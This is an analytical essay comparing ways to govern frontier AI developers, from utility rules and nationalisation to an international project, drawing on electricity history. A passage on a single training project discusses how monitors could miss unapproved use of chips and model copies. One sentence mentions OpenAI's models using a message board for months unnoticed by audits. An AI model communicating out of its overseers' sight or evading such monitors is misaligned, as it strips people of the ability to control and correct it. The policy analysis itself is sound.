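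Whether the leading AI developer can pull further and further ahead depends largely on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Suppose a new model takes 12 months to develop, each model doubles the speed of research, and each further advance takes three times as much work as the last. The next model takes 18 months and the one after it 27, so progress slows. If each advance takes only one and a half times as much work, the next models take 9 months and then less than 7, and in theory any number of models could be developed within four years. Limited chip supplies and slow experiments would slow progress before that happened, but nobody knows how soon.

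Diminishing returns are therefore a strong reason to doubt that one project could outgrow every state. They are a weaker reason to doubt that a coup could succeed, because plotters need only be stronger than the people defending the government, and an army could be ordered to adopt AI while businesses were still hesitating. Slow adoption would delay a gradual loss of bargaining power but might not prevent it. Even so, a delay of twenty years would give voters several elections in which to respond.

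## What arrangements lie between a single controller and unrestricted distribution?

Legislators who fear both a single AI project and unrestricted release can choose from many other arrangements, most of which resemble something governments have tried with electricity. The arrangements differ in who builds the models, who owns them and who can overrule the builder. Some work only while developers are willing to cooperate.

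### Private companies under utility rules

Under utility rules, private companies would keep building and selling AI while a public commission set their terms. Price control would achieve little, because a company could keep its price and supply a weaker model. A duty to serve every customer on equal terms and structural separation, which some states applied to power stations and wires, would both be more useful.

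In 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed separations of this kind for Amazon, Google and Facebook, which she called "platform utilities". *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), an opinion piece in Reason, replies that teenagers left Facebook without government intervention. That example is less reassuring for AI compute, whose ownership has become more concentrated. A separation rule could make Google choose between renting machines to Anthropic and training models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic would have less to fear from its supplier, but Google DeepMind might lose its guaranteed supply of chips.

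Some Democrats would go further and give AI companies a federal charter like a bank's, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books and close it, and similar powers would bind an unwilling developer. But established companies might help write conditions that keep out newcomers. Samuel Insull similarly wanted regulation partly because it came with an exclusive territory.

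A charter would also have to cover models that a developer uses only internally. The electricity commissions regulated companies that supplied the public, but they had little control over a factory that generated electricity only for its own use. Sales rules would likewise not apply to a developer's best model if the developer kept it for its own research, and that is the model someone planning to seize power would want.

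### Public operation

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose public ownership of the two companies if they fail commercially. In August 2026 they thought failure was plausible, because a frontier model loses its value within months and open competitors give similar models away.

Their plan would split each company in two. The research staff would work in something like a national laboratory, under congressional supervision. The data centres that run the models would become more like public power or water utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on charges. Britain's nationalised electricity industry similarly separated generation from local supply.

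Public owners could publish their methods, refuse advertisers' money and limit training to runs whose benefits justified the cost. They would also have less reason to race for investors' approval. But frontier AI would add a lot to the government's spending. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Congress already manages $200 billion of research and development. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about a fifth as much, although its customers paid for part of it.

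Schneier and Sanders would also cut the highest salaries to civil service levels and let dissatisfied researchers leave. If Google, Meta and SpaceX survived the crash, many of the best researchers might join them, leaving the public with two laboratories that were falling behind.

Several readers of the essay objected that the government could not be trusted with the technology, and one predicted that the current administration would use it for authoritarian control. Regional data-centre owners would offer some protection because they could refuse an improper request, but they could not stop a president who had the model running on the national laboratory's own machines.

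A bankrupt company would struggle to refuse nationalisation, but the proposal does not apply to profitable ones. It would therefore give the government control of failed developers and leave the most successful in private hands. Investors have not rejected Anthropic so far, and its shares rose even when it delayed its next model.

### A public stake in private companies

A government can also take shares in a company and leave its managers in place. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would give the public half of each company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, through a one-time tax paid in shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, a little over $1,000 for each American.

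That payment would give people an income from AI even if it replaced their jobs. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money when the senator introduced the bill, and a company without profits can rarely pay dividends for long. The fund might have to sell shares instead. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, the public's 50% stake, and the votes that come with it, would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

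Sanders wants the government to have control as well as income. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs'* quotes him saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. Reason reports that his plan would give the government voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" it considered bad for citizens. This could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model even if the developer objected, provided that the government's directors knew about the model and wanted to block it.

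Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's plan would give the government a reason to make sure the companies never fail. Owning shares would also give the government a reason to regulate the companies gently. If a strict safety rule cut the value of the shares by a fifth, the $7 trillion fund holding them would lose $1.4 trillion, and every citizen would notice the smaller payment from the fund.

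The fund would also own half of every leading American developer, much as the holding companies of the 1920s controlled utilities in many states. A common owner could ease the race by persuading competitors to slow down together. But a president who controlled the fund would have influence over all of them.

Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, supports a 50% public stake in AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (2026). Two weeks after the election, Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) called government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". The institute campaigns against monopolies, so opposition to the plan extends beyond people who want government to leave business alone. Sam Altman told Senator Sanders that he favoured public shareholdings but could not support 50%, according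 to Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as an example, holds no more than 10% of any public company.

A larger stake in a company doesn't always bring more control. The Trump administration owns about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, while a "golden share" in U.S. Steel gives it unusual power over that company's operations. TAG24 reports that officials disagree about what to do with any shares in AI companies. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prefers a sovereign wealth fund, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, would put the shares into investment accounts for children. Families might receive the same money either way, but a fund could vote all its shares together. Millions of separate account holders would probably have as little influence as the small shareholders in Insull's companies.

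TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing.

### A public supplier beside the private ones

A government can build its own AI without taking over anybody else's. Schneier and Sanders list public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore. Those countries, along with Germany and Australia, also have national supercomputing centres that let the public run AI models. These projects are well behind the frontier. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre published Apertus in 2025. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek's V3.

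The obvious precedent for a public AI laboratory is the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose electricity prices were a disputed yardstick for those of private utilities. A public laboratory could provide a better yardstick if it published its spending and training methods. Regulators who knew what its safety tests cost, for instance, could judge whether a private developer was exaggerating the cost of its own. The laboratory would also give universities and hospitals an alternative if a private company cut off their access.

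But a public supplier can't make a private developer do anything. If it caught up with the frontier, it would be one more competitor in the race, and if it stayed behind, customers with difficult work would still depend on the private companies. It would also have to buy its chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

### One project that trains models and sells nothing

Structural separation could also apply to the model itself. Hadshar and Davidson describe a single, closely monitored western project limited to pre-training and safety testing. The project could train its models further only as far as those jobs required, which would include making AI agents to help with its own research. More than five private companies would then adapt the model, build products, sell access and check its safety for particular uses.

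The project would have no western competitor to race. Since it could not sell services, it could not charge customers monopoly prices, and it would not have huge profits to spend on influencing politicians. If one company refused a customer or raised its prices, the customer could turn to others selling products based on the same model.

An electricity system operator is separate in a similar way, because it chooses which plants run but owns none of them. Neither the operator nor the training project competes with the companies that depend on it, so neither has a commercial reason to favour its own business over theirs. But if the operator abused its position, other people would still own the power stations, whereas the training project would own the one thing every company needed. An electricity system designed like the training project would have a single power station and several competing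 retailers.

Defining the project's job would be difficult, because developers now make much of their progress through reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Suppose the project used 10^27 FLOP to pre-train a model and five companies each used another 10^27 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The companies could still race one another at the stage the law left open. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit the companies' training too, which would make the design less simple.

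The project would also have to decide how to share the model. If it gave each company the weights, thieves could steal them from several more places. If it kept the weights and ran the model for the companies, it could see their customers' requests and cut any company off. Equal-access rules like those FERC imposed on transmission lines would help. But even after those rules, transmission owners had many ways to favour their own plants, so some states encouraged utilities to sell their power stations.

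The greatest difficulty is that the project needs to use its own models. Its research agents would be more capable than anything on sale, and a few people inside the project could give them other work. Monitors could compare the chips' running time with a list of approved jobs, but even small gaps would matter. If the project had 100,000 chips and the monitors could account for 99% of their time, the missing 1% would equal 1,000 chips running continuously. If eight chips could run 100 copies of the model at once, 12,500 copies could be doing work that nobody outside the project had approved.

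The monitors would therefore need to see what the models were doing as well as how much computation they used, and be able to raise the alarm without the project's permission. Several monitors who answered to different authorities, such as Congress, the courts and an allied government, would be safer, because monitors who all answered to the president could do little about a president who wanted to misuse the project. Even those who proposed the design say more work is needed to establish whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

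Congress could bind unwilling American developers by banning all other pre-training above a certain size. The ban would take away the main business of several of the world's most valuable companies, and it would not apply in China.

### An international project

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of mostly democratic countries build AGI together. It models the project on Intelsat, an organisation that countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because chip production depends on them. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would not be a founder but could invest later under the name Chinese Taipei. Other countries, including China, could also join.

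The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and votes would depend on shareholdings. The United States would have 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other members and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include which company to hire, what principles to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. If all the shares carried votes, the nine founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass a decision. Forethought's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty leaves this out. The United States would need the support of at least five other founders under the summary's rule, whereas under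 the draft treaty it could act without any of the other eight if countries with another 15% of the votes supported it.

Members would not allow anyone outside the project to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP unless the project approved and could verify that the model could not automate AI research. The limit could change as training methods improved. Members would have to replace the whole agreement within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner.

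A deadline protects the smaller members only if they still have something to bargain with when it arrives. Once the United States had AGI, it might no longer need Dutch lithography machines or Japanese chemicals. Forethought therefore proposes putting half of the project's computing power outside the United States, installing kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use, and giving each founder part of the encrypted weights.

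Shamir's secret sharing could divide control of the weights by splitting the key that decrypts them. In a much simplified example, the key is the number 7 and the project draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives one member the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and a third (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one member alone can't work out the key. With a more complicated curve, the project could require six of the nine founders to cooperate. This would protect the weights in storage, but the machines have to decrypt them to run the model, so the company operating the machines might still be able to copy or misuse the model.

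A founder might use a kill switch by mistake. If each of the nine founders could shut the project down alone and had a 1% chance of doing so by mistake, there would be an 8.6% chance (1 − 0.99⁹) that at least one did. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such a switch, and suggests that each founder might instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

The project would make it harder for one country to rule through AGI, and a monopoly would give it time to slow down at dangerous moments. It would also concentrate power in one organisation more than a system of several well-regulated companies would. The history of electricity offers no close precedent. Britain's grid board coordinated stations across council boundaries, but Parliament could compel the councils to cooperate, and nobody has that authority over sovereign states.

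Members could bind developers in their own territory by law. A country that refused to join and trained a larger model without permission would lose its AI-related trade with members, but it could keep training with the chips it had. Forethought's author thinks, without much confidence, that an international project is probably the best feasible arrangement. He has become more hesitant since first proposing it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem to him more likely to make AI safe.

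### Decentralised control inside limits

In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers argues against both a single authority and complete decentralisation. He criticises activists who want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. In passages that Belshaw quotes in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers writes that their theory doesn't explain when expertise is legitimate or how to stop a powerful group from taking over a community body.

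His alternative is to give decisions to the people who know most about each use. A medical board would decide how doctors may use a model, for instance, and an open-source community would govern its own software. Most of these bodies already exist. States would decide the few questions local bodies cannot settle, such as how to protect frontier models' weights and which abilities are too dangerous to release. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities, so capturing one regulator would not be enough.

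The fire insurers who wrote early rules for indoor wiring are a precedent for Chalmers's idea. They neglected linemen's deaths, which cost them nothing. This suggests an extra condition, that an organisation needs to bear some of the harm it is supposed to prevent.

A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay makes a related objection, that medical boards, insurers and purchasing officers will approve what a powerful company wants if refusing would lose them business or bring retaliation.

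Chalmers concedes that a handful of companies would still control the most powerful models, however many local bodies there were. A medical board that forbids doctors to use a model still cannot stop its developer from training the next one. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) identify the same gap in the European Union's AI law. They argue that legislators who compare AI to electricity concentrate on how people use it and pay too little attention to who controls its development. Their proposal also divides authority among several levels of government and institutions, with checks among citizens, the state, companies and AI systems. In both designs, the state is responsible for making unwilling developers comply.

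### Checks already in place

The broadest American check is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any faults.

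Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also does not create a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. An auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees aim to meet by the same January date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are ready. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticises a proposed federal framework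 because its audits and evaluations depend on earlier steps that the framework does not mention.

Smaller developers had little say in any of this. In August the government discussed frontier rules with the biggest companies and kept the terms private, which annoyed smaller laboratories (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter expects that voluntary commitments like these may gradually change what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign (*What's In A Name?*, 2026). A court could then hold a careless developer to the accord's standard, but only after an accident had happened.

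Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working on site might notice something like the message board that OpenAI's models used for months, which an annual audit could easily miss. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and voluntary standards for the American grid did not prevent the 2003 blackout.

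State laws are enforceable but fairly mild. California's 2025 law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. As passed, it did not require an outside audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the cost of a $10 billion model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The European Union can do more. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test the model itself, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This would be enough to influence most developers that want European customers. A developer that didn't want them could stop selling in Europe and keep training elsewhere, and nobody could withdraw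 open weights that people had already downloaded.

### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new Congress meets in January. According to the National Law Review, Democrats will probably begin with hearings and demands for documents. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours. The companies can decline for now, but committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas in the new Congress. The review also describes Congress as much less likely now to override state AI laws.

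New federal laws will be harder to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and The Business Times reports that Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with. The same article proposes that Congress make the September commitments legally binding, which the companies might find difficult to oppose after signing them. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* points out that even if a bill fails, the majority can investigate companies and question their executives in public.

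Several of the proposals would bind unwilling developers. El-Sayed wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which can keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it is safe. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

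The other measure, the FRONTIER Act, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension could cover development and internal use as well as sales, so it would apply to private models that utility rules would not cover. The secretary would first have to know about the danger, so this power would depend on the bill's audits and incident reports.

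The act would also give one member of the president's cabinet the power to stop any frontier developer. A secretary could use it against a company that had offended the president and spare a more dangerous company that the president favoured. State electricity commissions usually had several members, who held hearings and gave reasons that a court could review. Months of hearings would be too slow in an emergency, but Congress could let the secretary act immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within days.
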